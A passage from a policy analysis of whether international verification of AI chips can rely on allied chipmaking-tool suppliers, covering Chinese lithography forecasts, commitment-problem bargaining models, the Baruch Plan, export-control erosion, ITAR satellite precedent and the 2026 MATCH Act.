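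| EUV, product | ASML demonstration machine (2006) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

Together the methods give 2032–2038 for immersion DUV and 2037–2044 for EUV. The ends of each range depend on which events the forecasters chose, so the ranges are not confidence intervals, and other reasonable choices would move them. For example, ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding 14 years to Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype gives 2039, one year past the immersion DUV range.

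The forecasters call these results base rates, a starting point to adjust. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML employees, can take apart imported machines and has far more state money. AI may also speed up some of the research. But Chinese component makers have less experience than Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to try inferior domestic scanners. This reluctance could slow progress because toolmakers improve their machines by watching them process real wafers.

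Another reason to expect immersion DUV somewhat sooner is that SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML scanners, so a Chinese toolmaker can start with a customer that knows the process. The years between ASML's 2007 machine and TSMC's 7 nm production, by contrast, include the time the industry took to need such chips and work out how to make them.

### Do the July deliveries refute it?

The forecast was for when fabs would use Chinese machines to make 7 nm-class chips at commercial scale, and ASML's history shows that this can take a long time after the first deliveries. The forecasters had already taken into account Yuliangsheng's prototype and its goal of mass production in 2027. Some coverage still treated the July news as an embarrassment for the forecast. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when production began.

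If Aishengna's 2026 scanner is as good as the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009, the product method's dates for China move one year earlier. ASML took six more years to ship a 7 nm-capable scanner, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. The same gaps would put a Chinese 7 nm-capable scanner in 2032 and 7 nm production with it in 2035. A Chinese fab making advanced chips on dozens of domestic scanners in the late 2020s would be much stronger evidence against the forecast.

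The investment bank UBS is more optimistic. In September 2026 its analysts estimated that China would reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years, or roughly 2028–2031. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. According to TrendForce, the UBS estimate covers immersion scanners in general, while the AI Futures Project counts only scanners that fabs use to make 7 nm chips at scale. If China produced many 28 nm-class scanners in 2030, it would meet the UBS milestone but not the AI Futures Project's.

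The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts nearly agree on EUV. UBS analysed patents on light sources and lasers and placed China about where ASML stood in 2004, some fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Adding fifteen years to 2026 gives 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and EUV machines close to commercial use.

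### Three different dates

None of these forecasts directly answers when supplier-based verification would fail. That depends on three events, which could be years apart.

China already has chipmaking tools that no foreign vendor has a record of. In etching, deposition and dry lithography, it has had them for years. In immersion lithography, the first was probably the Yuliangsheng scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025, so ASML's records no longer cover all of China's immersion scanners. The gap in the records is still small, but it could matter under a strict limit on computing power.

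No public evidence shows that China yet has an advanced fab that can run without foreign service. Such a fab would need spare parts, materials and engineers for every step, and each advanced Chinese fab still depends on ASML scanners and imported resist. Senior figures in China's chip industry have proposed a trial 7 nm production line with only Chinese equipment as a goal for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. But a fab could do without foreign service before China can replace every foreign machine. Chinese fabs already use third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML scanners running.

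Allied leverage could outlast both of those events, because a fab might manage with Aishengna's scanners and still much prefer ASML's, which work faster and waste fewer wafers. The leverage will also end at different times for different tools. It has already shrunk in etching and deposition. In immersion lithography it could fade around 2030 if UBS is right, or in the mid-2030s if the AI Futures Project is. The Next Web argues that Dutch export licences for immersion scanners will lose their force well before China can build an EUV machine, which would leave EUV as a source of leverage for longer.

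## Must verification be agreed while allied toolmakers still dominate?

States could still agree on inspection after allied toolmakers lose their lead, but the allies would have less to offer in exchange. Chinese chipmakers now want allied scanners and servicing. Based on the main forecasts for immersion lithography, they may stop needing them sometime between 2028 and 2038. This is the argument for agreeing on verification soon. Its weakness is that China could accept inspectors while it needs foreign tools and expel them once it doesn't.

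### The argument in five steps

1. Allied chipmaking tools are valuable to China.
2. Their value falls as Chinese substitutes appear.
3. Access for inspectors is costly for China to grant, so China will want something in return.
4. Inspection rights, once established, outlast the leverage that bought them.
5. Delay therefore lowers the chance of an agreement.

Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) that the United States and its allies control nearly every critical point in the advanced chip supply chain, and that China can't easily replicate this. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing as wanting both access to the best American chips and an industry that can do without them. That supports both the claim that foreign technology is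 valuable to China and the claim that its value will fall.

China has already shown that it will turn down foreign hardware. American regulators approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities have not let domestic AI companies buy them, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Chinese fabs still buy foreign scanners, so tools remain a better source of leverage than chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that more efficient algorithms and smuggling reduce the value of controlling hardware. Both could weaken allied leverage even if Chinese toolmakers made no progress.

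*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a recurring trade-off in arms control, in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that it endangers the other.

The claim that inspection rights would last after supplier leverage is gone has the least support. The history of nuclear verification gives it some support, because inspection systems tended to grow once they existed. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to ensure that shared export controls survive if a country later decides to break the agreement, and MIRI's draft treaty restricts tool sales because a member might build up its fabs and then withdraw.

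*The Closing Window* comes closest to concluding that delay is harmful. It argues that keeping the supply chain concentrated and tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. Yet it rates states' refusal of verification as reversible, unlike the release of autonomous AI models, which it considers almost impossible to reverse. A government that refuses inspectors this year could admit them later, though they might then have more fabs and tools to find.

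### How long would a deal stay possible?

Suppose that relief from export controls is worth 100 to China today and loses 15% of its value each year as Chinese tools improve. Admitting inspectors costs China 50, and China thinks there is an 80% chance that the allies will honour the relief. After $t$ years, China gains from a deal only if

$$0.8 \times 100 \times 0.85^{t} \ge 50$$

The left side starts at 80 and falls to 50 after about 2.9 years. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the deadline depends on.

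| Odds that relief is honoured | Cost of access | Yearly loss of value | Deal stays possible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 15% | 2.9 years |
| 60% | 50 | 15% | 1.1 years |
| 80% | 30 | 15% | 6.0 years |
| 80% | 50 | 5% | 9.2 years |

If China put the odds below 50%, no deal would be possible even today. Trust in the offer therefore matters as much as the pace of Chinese engineering, and recent American policy gives China reason to doubt that relief would last. Chatham House recounts that President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them. Chung describes a trade in which Washington suspended for one year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, in return for a pause in China's controls on rare earths.

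The example leaves out two things that could lengthen the window. If AI becomes more valuable, so do the machines that make AI chips, and relief could gain value for a while before Chinese substitutes catch up. China might also want to inspect American fabs. If it valued that at 20, relief would have to be worth only 30 to China, instead of 50, for it to accept a reciprocal deal, and the window would last six years. If it valued those inspections at 50 or more, it would need no relief and there would be no deadline.

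### Sign now, leave later

The theory of shifting power explains why China might accept inspection now and end it later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One answer is that nobody can enforce a rising state's promise not to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may attack while the odds are still good.

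Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in return for peace, but everyone would have seen that the promise was unenforceable once Russia had grown stronger, so it wasn't worth proposing.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining can break down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides jointly gain by avoiding a fight. In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction $d$ of whatever is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning will soon go up by $\Delta$. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now whenever

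$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

The rising state has no such reason to hurry. In Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states keep the peace while their relative power increases, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*. Inspection is much less drastic than war, but a state whose toolmakers are improving faces a similar choice. It can accept inspectors, use the foreign tools it gets in return to build up its fabs, and leave the agreement when its own tools are good enough.

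The earlier example can show when that might happen if its figures are treated as yearly amounts. If China has signed and the allies are delivering all the promised relief, China gains 100 from staying in during the first year and loses 50 every year. If the gain shrinks by 15% a year, it falls below the loss after about 4.3 years, and China would do better to leave. If leaving would itself lose China 20 a year, for instance through sanctions or lost access to American fabs, it would stay for about 7.4 years. China would therefore keep accepting inspections after the allies' leverage fades only if it had some other reason to.

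One remedy Fearon mentions is that a rising state may give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. In chipmaking, China could accept limits on how fast it adds domestic tools, and the United States could accept similar limits on its own fabs. China would probably demand more in return for this than for inspection alone, because it would be giving up the growth that is improving its bargaining position.

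According to a result Powell also discusses, two states can bargain through a long series of concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump in power can make them fight. This bears on what the allies should offer. Servicing and spare parts resemble small concessions because the allies can stop supplying them, whereas a delivered EUV scanner is closer to a sudden jump.

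### Records that survive an exit

Even if China later left the treaty, the inspectors would keep what they had learned. Powell's model leaves this out because it assumes that both sides already know everything relevant, while a treaty body starts out knowing much less.

Suppose inspectors count 200 immersion scanners in a country, record their serial numbers and locations, and find that domestic toolmakers are adding 20 a year. The country then expels them. Two years later, outsiders would estimate 240 scanners if they assumed production had stayed level, or 280 if they assumed it had doubled. Their estimates could be wrong, and the error would grow each year, but they would start from a verified count. They would also know which buildings to watch by satellite and which firms made the parts.

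The later verification starts, the more inspectors will have to reconstruct about who owns existing equipment. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Chipmaking tools are larger and far fewer, but tracing them will get harder as Chinese fabs install machines that no foreign vendor has recorded.

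North Korea shows both the value and the limits of early records. When it first admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The discovery gave other governments an early warning and set off years of diplomacy, but North Korea still built a bomb.

A baseline therefore makes early inspection useful even if the agreement fails. It also gives China a reason to refuse inspection, since its rivals would keep the information after the relief ended.

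### Why parity might help

The imbalance itself creates some of the obstacles to agreement. A state that accepts inspectors under pressure has to explain to its own officials why it gave in, and may suspect that the stronger side will demand more. A state near parity can accept a rule because it binds both sides equally. Zaidi and Dafoe include parity among the circumstances that might have made nuclear control possible in the 1940s, because equal powers could more easily have identified a symmetric bargain.

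The side with the lead may not want to bargain either. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Chung takes a similar view and would preserve the gap in chip production and extend the controls to all immersion scanners that can make advanced chips. Powell's theory helps explain this position, because if China is likely to leave an agreement once it catches up, the allies may prefer to use their advantage while they still have it rather than bargain with it.

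So the allies may be least willing to bargain when they have the most to offer. In that case, a deal is possible only after they start to worry about losing their lead and before they lose it.

Parity might not limit competition in AI as it did in nuclear weapons, though. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. Two states with equal chip industries might therefore both want to keep building.

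States can agree to a symmetric rule even when their power is unequal. When states negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers offered to put their own commercial plants under IAEA safeguards, which reportedly did much to ease other states' fears of a commercial disadvantage. The United States could likewise offer to open American fabs to inspection while its allies still lead in tools.

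### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test came in 1946, when the United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. That March, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The consultants thought that inspection would not be enough. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The United States would hand over its own bombs and plants in stages. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

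Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would not have to disclose anything in return.

Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, saw the problem with this. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

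Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite sequence. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

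Inspection was the other obstacle, because Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. In October, one of his delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the Commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

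In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a narrower plan that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The Commission rejected it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, surprising most American intelligence and military planners.

A central atomic authority may never have been achievable, even before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on the lessons for AI, describes that test as effectively closing the window for such an authority, and the timing fits. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and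 that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. Making the same offer a year earlier would probably not have led to an agreement.

American confidence in the monopoly was one of those causes. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. They saw little need to make concessions. This supports the worry that a state with a large lead won't bargain seriously, and is a reason to be wary of counting on the extra time that the later forecasts for Chinese tools suggest.

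The episode is less informative about whether export-control relief could be traded for access. Baruch asked for Soviet secrets immediately in return for American disarmament later. The United States had nothing to offer in the meantime, because it wasn't supplying the Soviet atomic programme with anything the programme needed. Allied toolmakers supply Chinese fabs now, and could provide or withhold something of value at each step. China also has more than information to bargain with, including its control of critical minerals.

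The nuclear case does not show that waiting for parity works, either. The end of the American monopoly brought an arms race, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The two superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and they relied on satellites to check compliance. They first agreed to let each other inspect their missiles in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, 38 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

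All this comes from a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they recommend studying how officials decided rather than drawing lessons from it.

### Building an incomplete system early

Baruch's plan would have created a complete system of control while trust was falling. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker instead recommends that states start with limited verification for AI, with legal powers and inspection methods that they could extend when political support grew. Researchers would meanwhile develop ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

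Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered every declared nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union first monitored each other by satellite, then inspected intermediate-range missiles, and later long-range ones. Officials who once considered short-notice inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty accepted them after years of experience with milder ones.

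As a first step on chipmaking tools, China and the United States might each open one fab to inspectors and declare the scanners inside it. This would give inspectors practice and let both governments learn how much a visit reveals, though it would not stop a determined cheater.

In the earlier example, starting with a limited system can extend the time available for a deal if experience with it makes the full system easier for China to accept. If that experience lowered the burden of access from 50 to 30, the window would lengthen from 2.9 years to six. Without such a change, a limited system that imposes a fifth of the burden and brings a fifth of the relief leaves the window at 2.9 years. A small system is also easier to agree on when the leading side is reluctant to give much away.

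The danger is that states come to rely on a system with known gaps. The negotiators who designed the IAEA's safeguards around 1970 gave inspectors little power to look for secret facilities, partly because they thought a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle would be too difficult for most states to build. Iraq later came close to making a bomb in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. A treaty that relied on the difficulty of building a complete domestic toolchain would make the same assumption.

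Baker therefore particularly emphasizes flexible powers. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Each state had to ratify broader access, which took years longer, and some still haven't agreed to it. An early agreement on chipmaking tools that covered only imported scanners could let its members add domestic ones later by a vote alone.

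## Do export controls weaken the leverage they create?

Export controls probably do weaken the leverage they create, but much more for some tools than for others. A control gives the allies something to offer, because they can promise to lift it. It also gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, and the offer loses value as those toolmakers improve. Controls have probably sped up that improvement in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already made usable machines. In immersion lithography, Chinese fabs responded mainly by stockpiling ASML's scanners.

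### How a ban can help a rival

A Chinese toolmaker with an inferior machine used to have trouble finding its first customers. Fabs lose money on every wafer a bad machine ruins, and they could buy better machines from ASML or Applied Materials. Without customers, the toolmaker had little revenue and few chances to see how its machine performed over thousands of wafers.

If a ban stops a fab from buying the better foreign machine, the fab has to choose between an inferior local one and none. It buys a few local machines and helps the toolmaker fix them. The toolmaker uses the revenue and production data to build a better model, which attracts other fabs. Eventually, some fabs may prefer the local machine even if the allies lift the ban.

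The threat of a ban can have the same effect. Suppose an imported scanner and a Chinese one cost the same and last ten years. The imported scanner does 100 units of work a year and the Chinese one does 40. Each year, there is a chance $p$ that foreign governments cut off servicing and the imported scanner stops for good. Its expected lifetime work is

$$100\sum_{t=1}^{10}(1-p)^t$$

With no risk, the imported scanner does 1,000 units of work and the Chinese one does 400. At a risk of 10% a year, the imported scanner's total falls to 586, and at 20% it falls to 357. The fab does better with the Chinese scanner once the risk passes about 18%. If experience in fabs then raises the Chinese scanner's output to 60 units a year, that threshold drops to just under 10%.

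ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on ASML's motives.

### Chips, tools, components and servicing

The effect on Chinese toolmakers depends on what the allies restrict.

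A ban on AI chips makes Chinese buyers turn to chips made in China, so Chinese fabs need more chipmaking tools, both domestic and foreign. Many will import tools if they still can, and allied tools become more valuable to them. This effect may only now be reaching full strength. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Most came from wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. As that stock runs out, Chinese fabs have to replace it with their own output.

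A ban on whole tools helps local toolmakers most where they already have a substitute. If Lam Research can't sell an etching tool to a Chinese fab, Naura or AMEC may get the order. No company other than ASML sells EUV scanners, so blocking those sales doesn't send the orders to a competitor.

Controls on components can also erode the leverage they create, because they give Chinese component makers new customers. But the controls slow Chinese toolmakers in the meantime. Late deliveries of Japanese parts, for example, have already held back Aishengna's immersion scanners.

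A ban on servicing lowers the value of the foreign machines that China already has, and makes fabs wary of buying more.

A government that mainly wanted to preserve its leverage might therefore withhold parts from Chinese toolmakers while continuing to sell finished scanners to Chinese fabs. The fabs would have little reason to try local machines, and the toolmakers would struggle to build them. However, China would make more AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants to limit China's chip output now, recommends nearly the opposite. It would restrict whole tools first and components later, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one.

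### Would China have done this anyway?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on chipmaking tools, gives the main reply to the erosion argument in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). It points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors for over a decade, and argues that new restrictions would slow China down but not change that goal. If ASML stopped maintaining its scanners in China, the country's few expert lithography engineers would have to choose between keeping old machines running and developing new ones.

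CNAS is right about the Chinese government's goal, which is much older than the broad October 2022 US controls on chipmaking tools. But the argument that controls erode leverage is mainly about customers. The Chinese government wanted domestic scanners for two decades, and Chinese chipmakers still mostly bought from ASML. Controls can make those chipmakers cooperate with a policy they had good commercial reasons to resist.

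The point about engineers is stronger, because money can't quickly produce more people with decades of experience. Denying China new machines also gives its toolmakers fewer examples to take apart. This matters more for EUV, where China has none of ASML's machines to study, than for immersion DUV, where it already has many.

### What the sales figures can show

Chinese toolmakers' share of domestic equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after the 2022 controls, and sales at Naura, one of those toolmakers, also rose. The timing fits the argument that export controls erode the leverage they create, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from that of subsidies, pressure from the Chinese government or ordinary improvement.

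YMTC's move towards mostly Chinese tools is better evidence, because restrictions hit the company at a known time and it probably would not have switched so quickly without them. But YMTC is a single company, and it makes memory, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, the steps where Chinese tools are strongest.

Export controls seem to speed up substitution much more where local firms are close behind foreign suppliers than where they are far behind. Chinese firms have gained most in etching and deposition, where they already had products to sell. China has only a prototype EUV scanner, even though the allies have denied it these machines for longer than most other equipment.

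A cleaner test would compare fabs under US restrictions with similar unrestricted ones to see whether the restricted fabs bought more Chinese tools of the same type. This comparison has become harder since the end of 2025, because China's rule that half of new equipment must be Chinese pushes both groups to buy Chinese tools.

China has also bought more from allied toolmakers. SMIC and other Chinese firms spent $38 billion on equipment from the five largest in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to CNAS. Local toolmakers could still gain share because the whole market was expanding. The figures don't show that the controls had reduced China's dependence on foreign tools by 2024.

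Some of these purchases were probably stockpiling. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to more of ASML's immersion scanners until September 2024, which gave Chinese fabs about two years to buy ahead of tighter rules. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024 went to China, based on Chinese buyers' 70% share of its immersion sales. Sales data can't show how many of those the fabs would have bought anyway.

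Even one year's scanner purchases are large compared with what AI chips need. The institute estimates that each scanner can make at most 2.4 million exposures (passes over a wafer) a year. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the processors inside its AI chips. At the 30 working dies and 30 immersion exposures per wafer assumed earlier, that target would require about 53,000 wafers and 1.6 million exposures, less than one scanner's yearly maximum. Even if the number of exposures needed were ten times higher, seven scanners would be enough. Yields, memory and competing orders probably limit China's output of AI chips more than the number of scanners does.

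A ban on new immersion scanners could therefore take years to reduce that output, because fabs could move imported scanners from other products to AI chips. But the ban would encourage Chinese toolmakers immediately. The stockpile also changes what the allies can offer, because a fab with spare scanners needs fewer new ones but more parts and repairs.

### American satellites after 1999

The United States had a similar problem with satellites. In 1999 it began treating commercial communications satellites and their parts as munitions, after American satellite makers gave China technical advice about failed rocket launches. The State Department took over licensing under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and satellites with American parts could in practice no longer fly on Chinese rockets. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering satellites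 without ITAR-controlled parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

A widely quoted estimate is that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before the ITAR rules took effect to 50% some years later. How much of this decline ITAR caused is disputed. The telecoms boom collapsed soon after the rules took effect, and European manufacturers were improving with government support. Operators also ordered only about twenty large satellites a year, so a single contract could move the American share by five percentage points. Only a handful of satellites were sold as ITAR-free, so most of the lost share must have gone to other foreign satellites. Many of these still contained American parts, though some buyers may have chosen them to avoid delays in American licensing.

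Removing American parts was difficult even for an experienced manufacturer. In 2013, Thales Alenia Space gave up its ITAR-free line after an American supplier turned out to have sold it controlled parts as uncontrolled ones.

The satellite case differs from that of chipmaking tools because the main beneficiaries of the satellite controls were established companies in allied countries. Proposed US rules on chipmaking tools are meant to prevent allied companies from benefiting in the same way by binding the allies too. But the rules would cover allied machines partly because they contain American parts, which would give ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron a reason to redesign their machines without those parts. This would be hard for ASML, which gets light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. If the allied toolmakers succeeded, China would still depend on them, but the United States would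 have less control over what they sold.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026. The bill would require the US government to try to persuade allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they didn't do so by a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to restrict their companies' machines itself.

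The bill's terms have changed several times. The original would have banned selling immersion scanners anywhere in China (Office of Representative Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*) and servicing them there (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee then took up a narrower text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (US House of Representatives, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent terms.

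| | As introduced, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 | Terms reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of immersion scanners | Banned throughout China | US agencies decide which tools to control throughout China | Restricted |
| Servicing | Banned for immersion scanners and at fabs of five named firms | Needs a licence at advanced fabs | Needs US permission |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 | 150 days |

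The House text directs agencies to identify "key chokepoint" tools. To do so, they must work out how to tell whether China or another country of concern makes a comparable tool in high volume. That would focus the controls on machines that China can't yet replace, where the argument that controls erode leverage is weakest. The agencies would also consider components, including lasers, optics and light sources. The text states that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied technology or parts.

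Supporters see the bill as a way to use the allies' lead. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these tools China likely wouldn't be able to make its own chips "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China also recommends passing it (*Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*). Mast's claim is too broad, because China already makes chips in large numbers, but it fits the forecasts for advanced chips made entirely with Chinese lithography.

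The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026) and a few days later announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

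ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how the United States tried to coerce its allies in 1982. President Reagan ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because the controls threaten a few companies' profits rather than Europe's energy supply.

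As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as Scott's first sign of support for the chip measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to Faisal, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

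If the MATCH Act passes, the United States may find it harder to offer chipmaking tools in a negotiation. A president can now relax most export controls by changing regulations. ChinaTalk argues that the bill would prevent future administrations from offering advanced chipmaking tools, though a president might still have some discretion over how strictly to enforce it. The House text would expire after five years. If it became law this month, it would last until December 2031, the end of the period in which UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners. The law would then have made the allies' lead in immersion lithography difficult to use in negotiations for most of the time that lead remained.

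### What a servicing ban would do to the fabs

Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to work quickly. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. CNAS concludes that China's immersion scanners would degrade significantly within a year. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the advanced tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron now maintain to be inoperable within a year.

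ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of the engineers who service these machines are Chinese and live in China. If ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, fabs or local service companies could hire these engineers at higher salaries. Parts would be a bigger problem. A scanner's laser wears out, for example, and fabs get replacements from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many tools. ChinaTalk expects China to manage better with etching and deposition tools than with scanners, and thinks losing the ASML machines could stop China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

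Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service their tools in China's advanced fabs, yet SMIC has continued to make 7 nm-class chips. Chinese fabs can evidently manage without some of their vendors. But ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing their own machines throughout, so SMIC's experience doesn't show whether fabs could manage without those two as well.

### What it would do to verification

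If a servicing ban stopped the scanners, verifiers would have fewer chips to count. If local engineers kept the machines running, the same person might repair the same scanner as before, but ASML would no longer learn anything from the visit. Servicing also covers updates and training (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*), so ASML would stop seeing software changes too. American toolmakers are already in this position at China's advanced fabs.

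ASML's records would still list every scanner it had sold to China, which would give an upper limit on the number of ASML machines there, not counting any that buyers brought in through other countries. But the records of where each machine was and whether it worked would slowly go out of date.

Suppose the records list 300 scanners on the day ASML leaves, and over the next three years the fabs strip 60 of them for parts to keep the other 240 running. If a treaty then comes into force, inspectors will find only 240 scanners. China will say it scrapped the other 60, but a state that had moved them to a secret fab would say the same. If ASML had continued its visits, its engineers might have seen the machines being dismantled, and its records of parts sales would help inspectors check China's account. Without that evidence, inspectors would have to look for stripped frames, serial numbers on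 reused parts and maintenance logs written by the fabs' own staff.

A licence requirement, as in the terms reported in December, could avoid some of this. The Commerce Department might approve routine repairs provided that ASML reports each machine's location and condition, which would give the United States more information than it gets now. The department could also withdraw the licences later, so the allies would keep some leverage. But China might refuse to let engineers into its fabs if they were openly reporting to Washington, and denying nearly every licence application would have the same effect as a ban.

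## How did nuclear safeguards come to cover a state's whole territory?

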